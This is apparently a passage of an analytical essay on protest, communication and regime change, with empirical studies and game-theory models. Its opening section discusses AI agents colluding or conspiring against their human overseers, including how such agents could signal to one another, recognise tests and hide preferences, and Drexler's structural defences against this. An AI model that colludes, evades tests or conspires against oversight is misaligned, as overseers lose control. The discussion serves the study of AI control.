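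Losing control of an organisation is also an old problem. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI running an army could do more damage before its supplies ran out, but Hanson sees no reason to fear this more than a coup by human officers. Liability insurance could cover bystanders' losses from cars and planes. Hanson would rather save money now and spend it once people can see how AI systems behave in jobs where losing control would matter.

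The taxi example works because the scheduler visibly fails at its job, but the systems Christiano describes do their jobs well until nobody can replace them. Switching landlords protects a tenant only as long as the landlords have not formed a cartel, and Hanson's argument likewise depends on AIs continuing to compete even though they can talk to one another. His essay mostly asserts that they would. He also wrote that the machine-learning systems of the day did not seem "remotely inclined to mount a coup", but that was in 2022, when systems did far less on their own than today's agents.

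### Drexler's way of preventing collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler explains more fully why a cartel might fail. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could safely get answers from a group of extremely capable AI systems without trusting any of them, provided the group was arranged so that collusion was not worth the risk. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeats the conditions.

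| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Refusals | A partial conspiracy is enough | One refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
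| Knowledge | These facts are common knowledge | They know little about their shared situation |

Drexler thinks the right-hand column describes good engineering anyway. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them, so exposing a deceptive proposal would be part of what the critics were designed to do. Humans would choose a plan with advice from competing AIs, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and others would monitor budgets and results.

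Suppose a dangerous plan gets through only if every critic keeps quiet, and each has a 10% chance of speaking up, whatever the others do. With ten critics, the plan gets through about 35% of the time, and with fifty, about 0.5% of the time. But if the fifty are copies that always decide alike, it gets through 90% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety in general, arguing that combining imperfect safeguards helps only to the extent that they do not all fail in the same circumstances. Fifty critics from different companies may still be less independent than they look if the companies trained them on similar data with similar methods.

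Drexler's argument also covers a narrower case than Christiano's. A review panel can require every member's consent, so that one honest critic can stop a plot, but an economy full of AI agents has no such rule. If a third of a country's automated systems stopped obeying, the country could be in serious trouble even if the rest stayed loyal. Adding more systems would not necessarily help, because a plotter would have more of them to recruit. A dictator may prefer a small inner circle for the same reason.

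### What the conspirators would need

Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI systems have lasting hidden preferences. Hatz's agents keep theirs from round to round, and Christiano's keep theirs for years. Drexler would use fixed models that answer each question afresh, often with little information about the wider situation, so that a system would have no past grievance and no long-term plan that required waiting. Agents that remember their work and pursue a project for weeks are closer to those Hatz and Christiano describe. Even then, overseers can in principle look inside an AI system for preferences it does not express, which no secret police could ever do with people. They can also put copies of the same system through the same temptation thousands of times, though a capable system might recognise the test.

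Would-be conspirators also have to recognise one another. Identical copies could guess what the others want by consulting themselves, but different systems would need to signal to each other. An agent that received an invitation to revolt could not easily tell whether it came from an ally or a tester, because overseers can send as many false invitations as they like. Programs that could read one another's code might avoid this problem, if the code determined what they would do. The case for a conspiracy among very different AIs, which Yudkowsky's argument needs and Hanson doubts, therefore requires many more assumptions than the case for copies of one model all going wrong at once.

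How much AI agents gain by acting together depends partly on what humans offer an agent that reports the others. An agent that expects to be retrained whether or not it confesses has little reason to inform on the others, but one that does better by reporting a plot than by joining it endangers every plotter. Drexler's competing critics are meant to be agents of the second kind. But nothing forces a company to build them, and a company in a hurry may find it cheaper to run a thousand copies of its best model and let them talk freely. Drexler accepts that some people will deploy AI incompetently or maliciously whatever the experts recommend, and concludes that everyone else will need strong defences against the results.

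## Has cheaper communication brought regimes down?

The first three views can be tested against the past, because opponents of regimes have gained cheaper ways to communicate several times since the 1990s, first with mobile phones and later with social networks and group chats. There is little history to test the fourth against, because it concerns a population of machines that has barely begun to exist.

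Cheaper communication could produce more protest. It could also bring down a government, meaning that the leader or cabinet leaves office, or change the regime, so that several years later the country's inhabitants obey different people and institutions. There is good evidence for more protest, but people often cite it as if it also proved the other two effects.

### Leipzig, one Monday at a time

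The East German protests of 1989, one of the most closely studied protest cascades, needed no digital tools. Susanne Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953, which the authorities put down by force. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. From 25 September to 18 December 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row.

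Protesters in Leipzig already had a regular time and place to meet. According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, a small congregation had met at the city's St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. About 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989 with banners calling for an open country. Anyone who wanted to protest knew where to go, and knew that everyone else knew too. The figures below are the usual rough estimates, except for the November peak, which is Lohmann's.

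| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout | What people could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 6,000 | Thousands were willing to march outside the church |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 | Police violence was not keeping people away |
| 9 October | 70,000 | The security forces would not shoot |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Marching had become fairly safe |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | Opposition extended far beyond the activists |

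On 9 October 1989, thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting in Leipzig, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. The forces pulled back. Nine days later the ruling party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and the East German state ceased to exist on 3 October 1990. All three results therefore occurred in the East German case, which includes the Leipzig march.

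In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann interprets 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade that publicly revealed what kind of regime East Germany had. In Granovetter's riot, joining becomes more attractive as the crowd grows. In an informational cascade, people also learn from the crowd's size how many others have had bad experiences of the government. A march then changes minds only if it is larger than people expected, and moderate marchers have more influence than extreme ones. Seventy bus drivers and shop assistants in the street reveal much more than seventy well-known dissidents, because everybody already knew what the dissidents thought.

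If this is right, constant cheap communication could make such cascades rarer. The Monkey Cage's *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009) pointed out that Iranians already had some reformist newspapers and a freer civil society than East Germans, so they probably had a better idea of what others thought and learned less from a mass protest. The same should be true in a country whose citizens complain about the government on their phones all day, although each may still be waiting for the others to march.

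The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that Lohmann's model rests on unrealistic assumptions and uses too little evidence about what protesters believed. Surveys from 1990 suggest that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime, though respondents already knew how the protests had turned out, which may have affected their memories. If Opp is right, an AI agent that gave each citizen an accurate estimate of the odds might have led some of the protesters to stay home.

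The Leipzig marches were weekly, which gave the government six days to prepare for the next one, and by the third Monday it had its forces in place. The protest's slow pace would have been fatal if those forces had fired. Soviet tanks crushed the East German revolt of 1953, but in 1989 Moscow kept its troops in their barracks. Ordinary East Germans could not communicate much faster in 1989 than in 1953, so faster communication is a poor explanation for the different outcomes.

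### A social network in 625 Russian cities

The effect of social media on protest is hard to measure because cities with many users also tend to have more students and more money, and might have more protests anyway. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, the economists Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) found a way to separate the effect of VK, Russia's most popular social network, from these other differences between cities.

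Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly students there, who drew in friends and relatives from their home cities. Cities that sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users five years later. Sending more students a few years earlier or later made no such difference. If these differences in student numbers had nothing to do with a city's politics, they made some cities heavier users of VK than others in a way that was close to random.

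In December 2011, evidence of fraud in parliamentary elections set off protests across Russia. The original estimate was that 10% more users of VK, a Russian social network, in a city raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, whether in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997 to 2002 or in 2005.

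Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova's *Online Corrigendum* (2023) explains that one of the economists later found wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. The analysis adjusts for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the corrected coordinates, these two distances were almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98. The F-statistic, which measures how well the numbers of Durov's fellow students predict VK use, fell from about 11, just above the minimum of 10 that researchers usually want, to 0.7.

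Enikolopov and colleagues argue that this is a technical fault caused by using two nearly identical variables. They prefer to replace straight-line distances with driving distances, which raises the F-statistic to 14.4. The estimated effects of 10% more users are then about 4 percentage points and 18%. Using only one of the two distances gives similar results, so the fix seems reasonable, but they chose it after seeing the original method fail. An ordinary regression, which compares cities without using the student numbers, gives much smaller effects of about half a percentage point and 3%. Even the preferred estimate is compatible with effects from about 1.5 to 11 points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that VK increased protest than of the size of the increase.

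It also suggests that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate. If VK had worked by spreading damaging news about the government, support for the government should have fallen where VK was popular, but it did not fall and may have risen. *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary by the same economists, adds that for almost every city with a protest, activists had created a VK group where people could exchange practical details. VK had a larger effect in big cities, where logistics are harder, and protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. These findings fit the first view's premise that many people already want to protest and lack a way to coordinate.

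But all 625 cities had the same national government, so comparing them can show that more people protested where VK was popular, but not whether VK put the Kremlin in more danger. The government survived, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. Enikolopov and colleagues also warn that the protests surprised the authorities. A government that expects people to organise online can censor or manipulate what they read there.

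*Facebook Causes Protests* (2021) finds that Facebook access increased protest across countries, with a stronger effect where governments were either barely accountable or very accountable. This result, too, is about protest rather than whether governments survived.

### Mobile phones and recessions in Africa

Africa had about 80 million mobile phone users in 1999 and 477 million by 2008. Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared the growth of phone coverage with the number of protests from 1998 to 2012. Most of the new coverage allowed only calls, text messages and basic internet access.

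Phone companies may build masts in places, such as growing towns, where unrest is about to rise for other reasons. To isolate the effect of coverage, Manacorda and Tesei therefore used differences in lightning, which damages the equipment. Places with more lightning got coverage more slowly, and their pattern of protest was not unusual before phones arrived.

On average, coverage had no effect on protest, but it increased protest when the economy was doing badly. If national growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in an area with full coverage than in one with none. The effect was especially strong in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Cheap communication seems to have amplified grievances that already existed, as VK did in Russia.

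Survey data from the same study give a rare estimate of how strongly people respond to one another's protests. When the share of fellow citizens who protest rises by 10 percentage points, each person's own probability of protesting rises by about 6.5 points. If some outside event brings 10 people out of 100 into the street, they bring out 6.5 more, who bring out about 4, and so on, until the total levels off at about 29. This nearly triples the original protest but does not create a tipping point. A tipping point would require ten extra protesters to bring out more than ten others at some level of turnout. This happens in the example population, where raising turnout from 20 to 30 raises the number willing to march from 30 to 60. The African figure is an average, so the response could still be that strong in a particular city at a particular moment.

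Phone owners seemed to respond more than people without phones to both the economy and other people's participation, though Manacorda and Tesei call this evidence only suggestive. Their main comparison is between areas of the same country, so it has the same limit as the Russian study. It can't show whether coverage affects a president's survival in office, because covered and uncovered districts have the same president.

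### The day Egypt went offline

Protests in Egypt spread after the government cut off communication, which should have hurt the protesters if communication was helping them. In the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the government shut down the internet and the mobile phone networks. Hassanpour (2017) describes in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* how protests that had been confined to Tahrir Square and its surroundings then broke out all over Cairo. By 6 p.m. the crowds had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army, which stayed practically neutral. Mubarak left office on 11 February.

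Hassanpour argues that the shutdown made the unrest worse by dispersing it. In a blog post about an earlier version of the argument, Tom Slee (2011) explains that it uses a threshold model in which people watch their own contacts. Having many contacts can hold a person back if most of them are inactive. Suppose a Cairo resident will march if 30% of her contacts are marching. Four of her ten neighbours are marching, as are three of the 30 people she follows online. She stays at home because only 7 of her 40 contacts, or 17.5%, are marching. When the networks go down, she can see only her neighbours, 40% of whom are marching, so she joins them.

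By the same arithmetic, a shutdown can also keep people at home. A resident with quiet neighbours and rebellious online friends would have dropped out when the shutdown cut off those friends. Whether a shutdown helps or hurts a government therefore depends on where its boldest opponents live and whom they know. Hassanpour suggested two other mechanisms: the shutdown angered people who had taken no interest in politics, and it forced others to go out and talk face to face.

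Slee found the paper valuable but was not convinced. The paper reported that eight separate protests had replaced the single gathering at Tahrir, but several things besides the shutdown could explain that. The first protest, on 25 January, had been far larger than expected, and activists had already called the next one for the 28th, a Friday, when midday prayers gathered people at mosques across the city. *The Arab Spring* (2012), which presents a mathematical model of the revolution, concludes that the shutdown had little effect, because the protests were already so large that nobody needed the internet to know about them. *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (2013) argues from 15 interviews with activists that the shutdown backfired, but they were middle-class and used the internet and mobile phones more than most Egyptians.

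Nobody can say which explanation is right, because we can't observe what would have happened in Egypt without the shutdown. The case shows that a large protest can spread without digital communication, but not that shutdowns generally fail. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) dates the shutdown there to 8–25 January 2026. That shutdown coincided with a collapse in protest, though the security forces were also shooting people.

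Mubarak's fall did not produce a lasting change of regime. The army had been the decisive institution before 2011 and remained so afterwards. Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi president in 2012, but the army removed him in July 2013, and its former commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president the following year. The Reuters Institute's *Media, Revolution and Politics in Egypt* (2017) concludes that the internet neither makes nor sustains a revolution, but supports networks of dissent that are much harder to destroy than earlier ones. State propaganda had also become stronger, partly by using the same tools.

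### Nepal in September 2025

In Nepal, the government of Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli fell about thirty hours after the first large protest. On 4 September 2025, it had ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered under new rules. Young Nepalis had spent weeks sharing pictures of politicians' children enjoying expensive cars and holidays. The pictures continued to circulate on TikTok, which stayed online because it had registered.

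Almost everyone with a phone noticed the ban within a day or so, and it became common knowledge, unlike the shrinking of Egypt's bread loaves.

On the morning of 8 September, thousands of people, many in school or college uniforms, gathered in central Kathmandu and marched towards parliament. Some broke through the barricades, and police opened fire. By the end of the day, 19 people were dead. The home minister resigned that evening, and the government lifted the ban during the night, but by then the protesters were angry about the killings.

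On Tuesday, crowds defied a curfew and set fire to parliament, the main government complex, the Supreme Court and the homes of leading politicians. Oli resigned early that afternoon. At 10 p.m. the army took charge of security across the country. In all, more than 70 people died in the unrest, some in burning buildings.

Nepal now had no prime minister, and the protesters had no leader who could negotiate for them. Many of them turned to Discord, where a server called Youth Against Corruption had more than 100,000 members. They spent hours debating who should run the country, while the army's leaders met representatives of the protesters and wanted them to nominate someone. In the server's poll, about half of some 7,700 votes went to Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for fighting corruption. The president, the army chief and the protesters' representatives negotiated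 for two more days. Karki took office on 12 September, and the president dissolved the lower house and called an election for 5 March 2026.

This is the best evidence so far against Tufekci's argument that a crowd assembled online cannot make decisions. Within days of the first march, a leaderless movement had chosen a candidate whom the president and the army could accept. But the poll drew only 7,700 votes in a country of about 30 million, and the server could not reliably check who was voting or where they lived. The poll also could not make her prime minister. If the army had preferred somebody else, the people on Discord would have had no obvious way to make it accept her.

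The election went ahead on schedule. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded only in 2022, won decisively, and its candidate Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister. The parties that had taken turns in office lost badly. The change went well beyond the resignation of one cabinet, but the constitution, the presidency and the army all survived, and it is too early to know how differently the new leaders will govern.

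### Bangladesh and Morocco

Bangladesh's uprising of 2024 took longer. Students began protesting on 1 July against a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. After the first deaths in mid-July, the government imposed a curfew and cut off the internet for several days. The protests subsided, then resumed with a demand that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. On the night of 4 August, army commanders reportedly decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The next day huge crowds marched on Dhaka, and Hasina fled to India. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people had been killed.

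The economist Muhammad Yunus led an interim government until an election in February 2026, which the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won by a large margin. The students had organised the uprising, but a new party founded by leaders of their movement won only a handful of seats. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party was better placed to benefit from the uprising, as an older organisation that had governed before and had branches all over the country.

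Morocco's movement resembled Nepal's in its tools and speed. The Discord server of GenZ 212, named after the country's telephone code, grew to well over 100,000 members within days. Protests began on 27 September 2025, less than three weeks after Oli resigned. They followed the deaths of several women in a maternity ward in Agadir. The protesters wanted better hospitals and schools and the dismissal of the government, though they generally appealed to the king rather than opposing him. On 1 October gendarmes shot three people dead near Agadir. The authorities arrested many hundreds of others. Later that month the government promised to spend much more on health and education, and the protests faded with the prime minister still in office.

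The movement failed to remove the government, but it may well have influenced the budget. It also never tested the army's loyalty to the king, because the protesters were not asking him to step down.

### Was it speed or the army?

The table below compares five of these cases by how quickly events moved and what the armed forces did.

| Country | From first large protest to the leader's fall | What the armed forces did | Later result |
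|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | 23 days | Pulled back on 9 October | The state ceased to exist within a year |
| Egypt, 2011 | 17 days | Stayed practically neutral | An army-backed ruler by 2014 |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 35 days | Reportedly refused to fire on the final march | An established party won the election |
| Nepal, 2025 | About 30 hours | Did not fight to keep Oli in office | A new party won under the old constitution |
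| Morocco, 2025 | No fall | Remained loyal | Higher spending under the same king |

The speed of communication is a poor predictor of which protests succeeded. Protesters in Nepal and Morocco used the same platform in the same month, but only Nepal's government fell. Leipzig's marchers succeeded without a platform. The conduct of the armed forces is a better predictor. All four leaders who fell had lost the protection of the army or, in East Germany, of forces willing to shoot. Madagascar's president, for example, fell in October 2025 after an elite army unit sided with the protesters.

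The fastest falls do not lead to the deepest changes. East Germany's regime fell more slowly than Egypt's or Nepal's, but its fall brought much deeper change. This was partly because a larger and richer German state was ready to absorb the country, which protesters could not have arranged however well they coordinated.

But the army's decision may explain less than it seems to, because commanders look at the size of the crowd before deciding what to do. An officer in Dhaka on 4 August had good reason to think that shooting would fail. If cheaper communication makes crowds larger, it may also make soldiers less willing to fire on them. The reasoning may also be circular, since observers may infer that an army abandoned a leader mainly from the leader's fall. The explanation is most convincing where the army's decision is known to have come first, as reports suggest it did in Bangladesh.

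Armies also matter less where leaders leave office under ordinary rules. Bulgaria's government resigned in December 2025 after large protests in which young people were prominent, and the army did not have to choose a side. A parliamentary government that has lost its support can resign without fear of prison or exile, and its opponents only have to wait for an election. Faster coordination may therefore bring down cabinets in democracies more easily than it brings down dictators, though one resignation is weak evidence.

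The speed of events may still have determined whether Oli's government fell in Nepal, even if it did not determine what replaced it. The government had only one night between the shootings and the fires, and used it to make a concession that might have worked four days earlier. With a week between marches, as in Leipzig, it could have dismissed ministers, opened negotiations or brought in more troops, any of which might have saved it.

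### The governments that did not fall

Four of the five cases in the table are famous because a leader fell, and choosing cases this way can make almost any tool look powerful. Suppose 100 movements try to remove their governments, and 90 of them organise online. If nine of those 90 succeed, and one of the other ten does, the success rate is 10% in both groups, so organising online made no difference. But someone who studied only the ten successes would see that nine had organised online, and could mistake this for strong evidence that it helped.

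Failures are harder to study because many leave hardly any trace. A march organized on a Discord server that draws forty people does not make the international news. Chenoweth's data do include failed campaigns, and they show success rates falling in the 2010s, as smartphones spread. That counts against any simple claim that cheaper communication topples governments, but governments were also learning, and the data cover only movements that had already grown large enough to count as campaigns.

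Some of the missing cases could favour the first view. Manacorda and Tesei note that mobile phones may make governments more accountable and people better off, both of which would give people less reason to protest. A ruler who can read angry posts may cancel a price rise before anyone marches. Cheaper communication would then have changed government policy without producing any of the three results, and the change would not appear in a dataset of protests.

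## Do people join because they expect others to join?

Every calculation with the example population assumes that more people join when they expect a larger crowd. Crowd counts like those from Leipzig can't test this assumption, since a march could also grow because the same news has angered everyone. The studies of phones and social networks have a similar problem, because people use phones to learn where to meet and what the government has done, as well as how many others are going. To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers have to change only how many others people expect to join.

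### A march in Hong Kong

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues did this before Hong Kong's democracy march of 1 July 2016 (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). The march was held every year on the anniversary of the city's return to China. In 2003 it drew about half a million people, and the government withdrew a national security bill. The authorities generally tolerated the marches, but a crackdown was always possible.

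On 24 June the economists emailed a survey to all the undergraduates at one Hong Kong university. It asked whether they planned to march and what share of the other respondents they thought would, with a small payment for accurate guesses. About 17% planned to march. The average guess about these plans was 16%, but individual guesses varied widely. On 30 June the economists told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true share who planned to march and reminded them of their guesses. Two weeks later they asked everyone whether they had marched. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who answered all three surveys and had lived in Hong Kong since before high school.

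The 17% figure implied a larger crowd than expected for students who had guessed lower, and a smaller one for those who had guessed higher.

| | Students who had guessed too low | Students who had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 873 | 361 |
| Effect of the true figure on the turnout they expected | Up 4.5 points | Down 9.5 points |
| Share who marched without hearing the figure | 3.5% | 0.9% |
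| Effect of the true figure on their own turnout | Down 2.1 points | Up 6.4 points |

Both groups did the opposite of what a threshold model predicts. On average, each additional percentage point of expected turnout made a student about half a percentage point less likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking that estimate too literally, because hearing about fellow students also changed how much turnout people expected across the city.

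A response like this has no tipping point. If ten extra people marched by chance, about five others would stay home, two or three would come back in response to that drop, and turnout would settle at about seven more than before.

The result depends on only 37 marchers, 3% of the students. Among students who had guessed too high, the percentages work out at 18 marchers out of the 248 who heard the true figure and one out of the 113 who did not. Among those who had guessed too low, they work out at eight out of the 585 who heard it and ten out of the 288 who did not, a difference that is only just statistically significant by a lenient standard. The students also reported their own attendance, but a survey method that conceals individual answers suggested that they were candid about sensitive matters such as independence for Hong Kong, though not about supporting violence. If they had wanted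 to please the researchers, they would probably have reported following the crowd rather than avoiding it.

Hearing the true figure hardly changed total turnout. Of the students who heard it, 3.1% marched, compared with 2.7% of the rest. If AI agents had given all the students an accurate forecast, the forecast might mainly have changed who marched.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three reasons why a larger expected crowd might keep people at home, though the evidence for all three is only suggestive. First, a march may only need to be big enough to send a message, so someone who expects plenty of others can leave it to them. Second, the students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a bigger march. Third, joining a small march is a better way to prove one's commitment to friends. Consistent with this, the friends of students who marched after learning that the crowd would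 be smaller than they had thought held stronger antiauthoritarian views than the friends of other marchers.

People in the same country can also respond in opposite ways. For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues ran two field experiments in Germany before protests that were expected to meet counterprotests. Their 1,464 respondents supported either a right-leaning or a left-leaning movement, and saw either high or low official estimates of turnout on each side. The estimate for the opposing side made no difference to their willingness to go. A higher estimate for their own side made left-leaning supporters more willing and right-leaning supporters less willing. Hager and colleagues think social motives are stronger on the left. But they measured intentions, which are unreliable. Among the Hong Kong students, 17% planned to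 march and 3% did.

### Friends and classmates

Students at the same Hong Kong university responded differently to people they knew. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered some students 350 Hong Kong dollars (about 45 US dollars) to spend five minutes at the 2017 march collecting information for a crowd estimate. They made others a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations, to check that the money itself wasn't affecting students' politics. They divided the 849 students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year, and varied the share of each group that was offered money to go to the march.

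In 2017 the offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points, regardless of how many of a student's classmates also received it. In 2018 nobody got an offer, but students who had received one the year before were still about 5 points more likely to march than those who hadn't. This lasting effect appeared only in groups where at least half the students had received the offer. The effect was about 3 points in groups where half had received it and about 8 points where three-quarters had. Students in these groups had also made more new or closer friendships with politically active people.

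This experiment does not contradict the earlier one, because it varied how many classmates had a reason to go, not what each student expected. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that friends and strangers affect people differently. When more strangers march, one more person is less likely to be needed, whereas friends make the day more enjoyable and easier to arrange. An AI agent could handle the arrangements, but the friendships seem to have come from marching together.

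The best evidence for thresholds among acquaintances comes from Chile. In 2011, high-school students there skipped school on national protest days to demand changes to an expensive and segregated education system. *Collective action in networks* (González, 2020) uses attendance records to identify which of about 500,000 students were absent on 16 June, the day of the first very large protest. Each student's network was their current and former classmates, 80 people on average.

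Classmates might skip school together because they share a bad teacher or the same politics, rather than because they influence each other. To separate these explanations, González looked at people who had once been in class with a student's classmates but now attended a different school. Some of them had skipped school on 12 May for a smaller protest organised by university students. Their absence made the student's own classmates more likely to skip on 16 June, for reasons that had little to do with the student.

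Classmates' absence had no clear effect on a student until about half of the student's network was absent, and each further absence had the largest effect when 60 to 70% were absent. When the whole network skipped, the student's own probability of skipping rose by about 20 percentage points. This pattern resembles a threshold, but the response was too weak to produce a tipping point because, as with the protest responses in Africa, a one-point rise in the share of absent classmates raised a student's probability of skipping by less than one point.

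Mobile internet coverage made no difference to these effects, and they were stronger in small networks. González infers that pressure to conform mattered more than the flow of information. If so, faster messages would have added little. But missing a day of school takes less courage than facing riot police, and he estimates that only about 22% of the absent students in Santiago attended the main rally. Some of the others protested near their schools, and some may have stayed at home.

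### When one more person matters

In *Protest Puzzles*, the economist Mehdi Shadmehr tries to reconcile the Hong Kong result with threshold models. He assumes that people protest when they have a high enough chance of being decisive, meaning that the protest would succeed with them and fail without them. Whether a bigger expected crowd raises that chance depends on how many people the protest needs to succeed.

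Suppose a citizen has ten neighbours. A petition to the mayor will work if three people deliver it in person, while blocking the mayor's road takes nine. The citizen's choice to join determines whether the action succeeds only if exactly two neighbours join the petition, or exactly eight join the blockade.

| Chance that each neighbour joins | Chance of being decisive for the petition | Chance of being decisive for the blockade |
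|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.007% | 30% |

As the neighbours become keener, the citizen has less reason to help with the petition and more reason to join the blockade. In general, if a protest needs a share q of N other people and each joins with probability p, the chance of being decisive is proportional to

p^(qN) × (1 − p)^((1−q)N),

which is largest when p equals q. A modest goal therefore encourages people to leave the work to others, while an ambitious one, such as toppling a government, makes them want company.

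Shadmehr calculates that a citizen who is just undecided about joining has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being decisive, or about one in ten million in a country of ten million. A selfish citizen would stay home. But if the citizen values every other person's gain from a better government at one dollar, the total is worth about ten million dollars, and that small chance of securing it justifies a cost of about one dollar. Kuran's model leaves the benefits of a better government out of the decision, but this calculation suggests they could still matter to some people.

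Shadmehr's explanation does not fit Hong Kong perfectly. About 26,000 people marched in 2016, and it is hard to believe that many students thought the outcome depended on them, though the survey did not measure this. Fear of a crackdown may be a better explanation, and Cantoni and colleagues note that it would work differently under a harsher government. A larger protest may provoke authorities who tolerate small ones, but if every protest is illegal and a crackdown is practically certain, a larger crowd mainly spreads the danger among more people.

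Both arguments suggest that threshold models fit best when people are trying to bring down a dictatorship, but nobody can run a field experiment in that setting. The Hong Kong, German and Chilean studies all concern protests with more limited aims, so they do not refute the example population, though they suggest that its arithmetic would be wrong for an annual march in a tolerant city.

### Guessing whether a regime is weak

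When people do prefer to join alongside others, each still has to guess how strong the regime is and what everyone else has guessed. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out how these guesses interact in a 1998 model of speculators attacking a currency. Edmond's propaganda model and Danielsson and Uthemann's account of AI traders build on the same kind of game.

A regime has strength θ and falls if at least a share θ of citizens attack it. An attacker gives up c, which is between 0 and 1, and receives 1 if the regime falls and nothing if it survives. Someone who stays home receives 0 either way. The reward goes only to people who took part, as pride or a job under the new government might.

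If everybody knew θ exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria. Everyone might attack and win, or everyone might stay home because nobody else was attacking. Suppose instead that citizen i sees only a private signal

x_i = θ + σε_i,

where ε_i is a random error and σ is the typical size of the errors. Citizens have no other information about θ. Each attacks if the signal is below some cutoff x*, because a low signal suggests a weak regime. Let G(z) be the probability that an error is smaller than z.

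Now consider a regime at the critical strength θ*, just weak enough to fall. The share of citizens whose signals are below the cutoff must equal that strength:

G((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

A citizen whose signal is exactly x* must be undecided, so the chance that the regime will fall must equal the cost of attacking. With no other information about θ, that chance is the probability that the citizen's own error is large enough for the true strength to be below θ*:

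1 − G((x* − θ*)/σ) = c.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1 − θ* = c, or

θ* = 1 − c.

The size of the errors does not affect which regimes fall. If attacking costs 0.7, regimes weaker than 0.3 fall. Lowering the cost to 0.5 raises that threshold to 0.5, so a regime of strength 0.4 that would have survived at the higher cost now falls.

Better private information does not help the opposition here because a precise signal tells the undecided citizen how strong the regime is, but not whether other people's signals are slightly higher or lower. Shadmehr shows that the undecided citizen therefore considers every level of turnout equally likely, from nobody to everybody. If the errors follow a bell curve and attacking costs 0.7, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the cutoff signal from about 0.25 to about 0.295, but the critical strength stays at 0.3.

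Many regimes in this game survive even though every citizen would be better off if they all attacked. If everyone attacked the regime of strength 0.4, it would fall, and each citizen would gain 0.3 after subtracting the 0.7 cost of attacking. Binding promises to attack if others do would let citizens bring down any regime with a strength of up to 1. An AI agent that enforced such promises could raise the critical strength from 0.3 to 1, while one that only gave its owner a better private estimate of the regime's strength would leave it at 0.3.

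### What public news adds

Public news differs from private news because it creates common knowledge. Suppose citizens also see a public signal y, such as an independent report on the army's morale. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let the public signal have precision α and each private signal precision β, and suppose all the errors follow bell curves.

Citizens now combine the two signals, giving more weight to the more precise one. The same two conditions, that the critical regime just falls and the marginal citizen is undecided, lead to

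α(θ* − y) − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c),

where Φ⁻¹(s) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share s of the area to its left. If the left-hand side always falls as θ* rises, only one critical strength can satisfy the equation. The first term rises at rate α. The second falls at a rate of at least √β × √(2π), and falls most slowly when θ* is 0.5. There can therefore be several equilibria, for some values of y, if

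α/√β > √(2π), or about 2.51.

Suppose attacking costs 0.5, the public report puts the regime's strength at 0.5, and both signals have typical errors of 0.1. Both precisions are then 100, and α/√β is 10, well above 2.51. In one equilibrium, almost any regime with a strength between 0 and 1 falls, while in another, almost all of them survive. A third, unstable equilibrium lies in between, with a critical strength of 0.5. The report makes citizens' beliefs similar enough to sustain any of these equilibria, but it doesn't indicate which one to expect.

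If every citizen then gets an AI agent that reduces the typical private error to 0.01, β rises to 10,000 and α/√β falls to 1. Only one equilibrium remains, and regimes weaker than 0.5 fall. People now rely more on their own signals, so they can no longer be sure that others will react to the report as they do. A public report with a typical error of about 0.06 would bring back the other equilibria, even though that error is six times as large as the typical private error.

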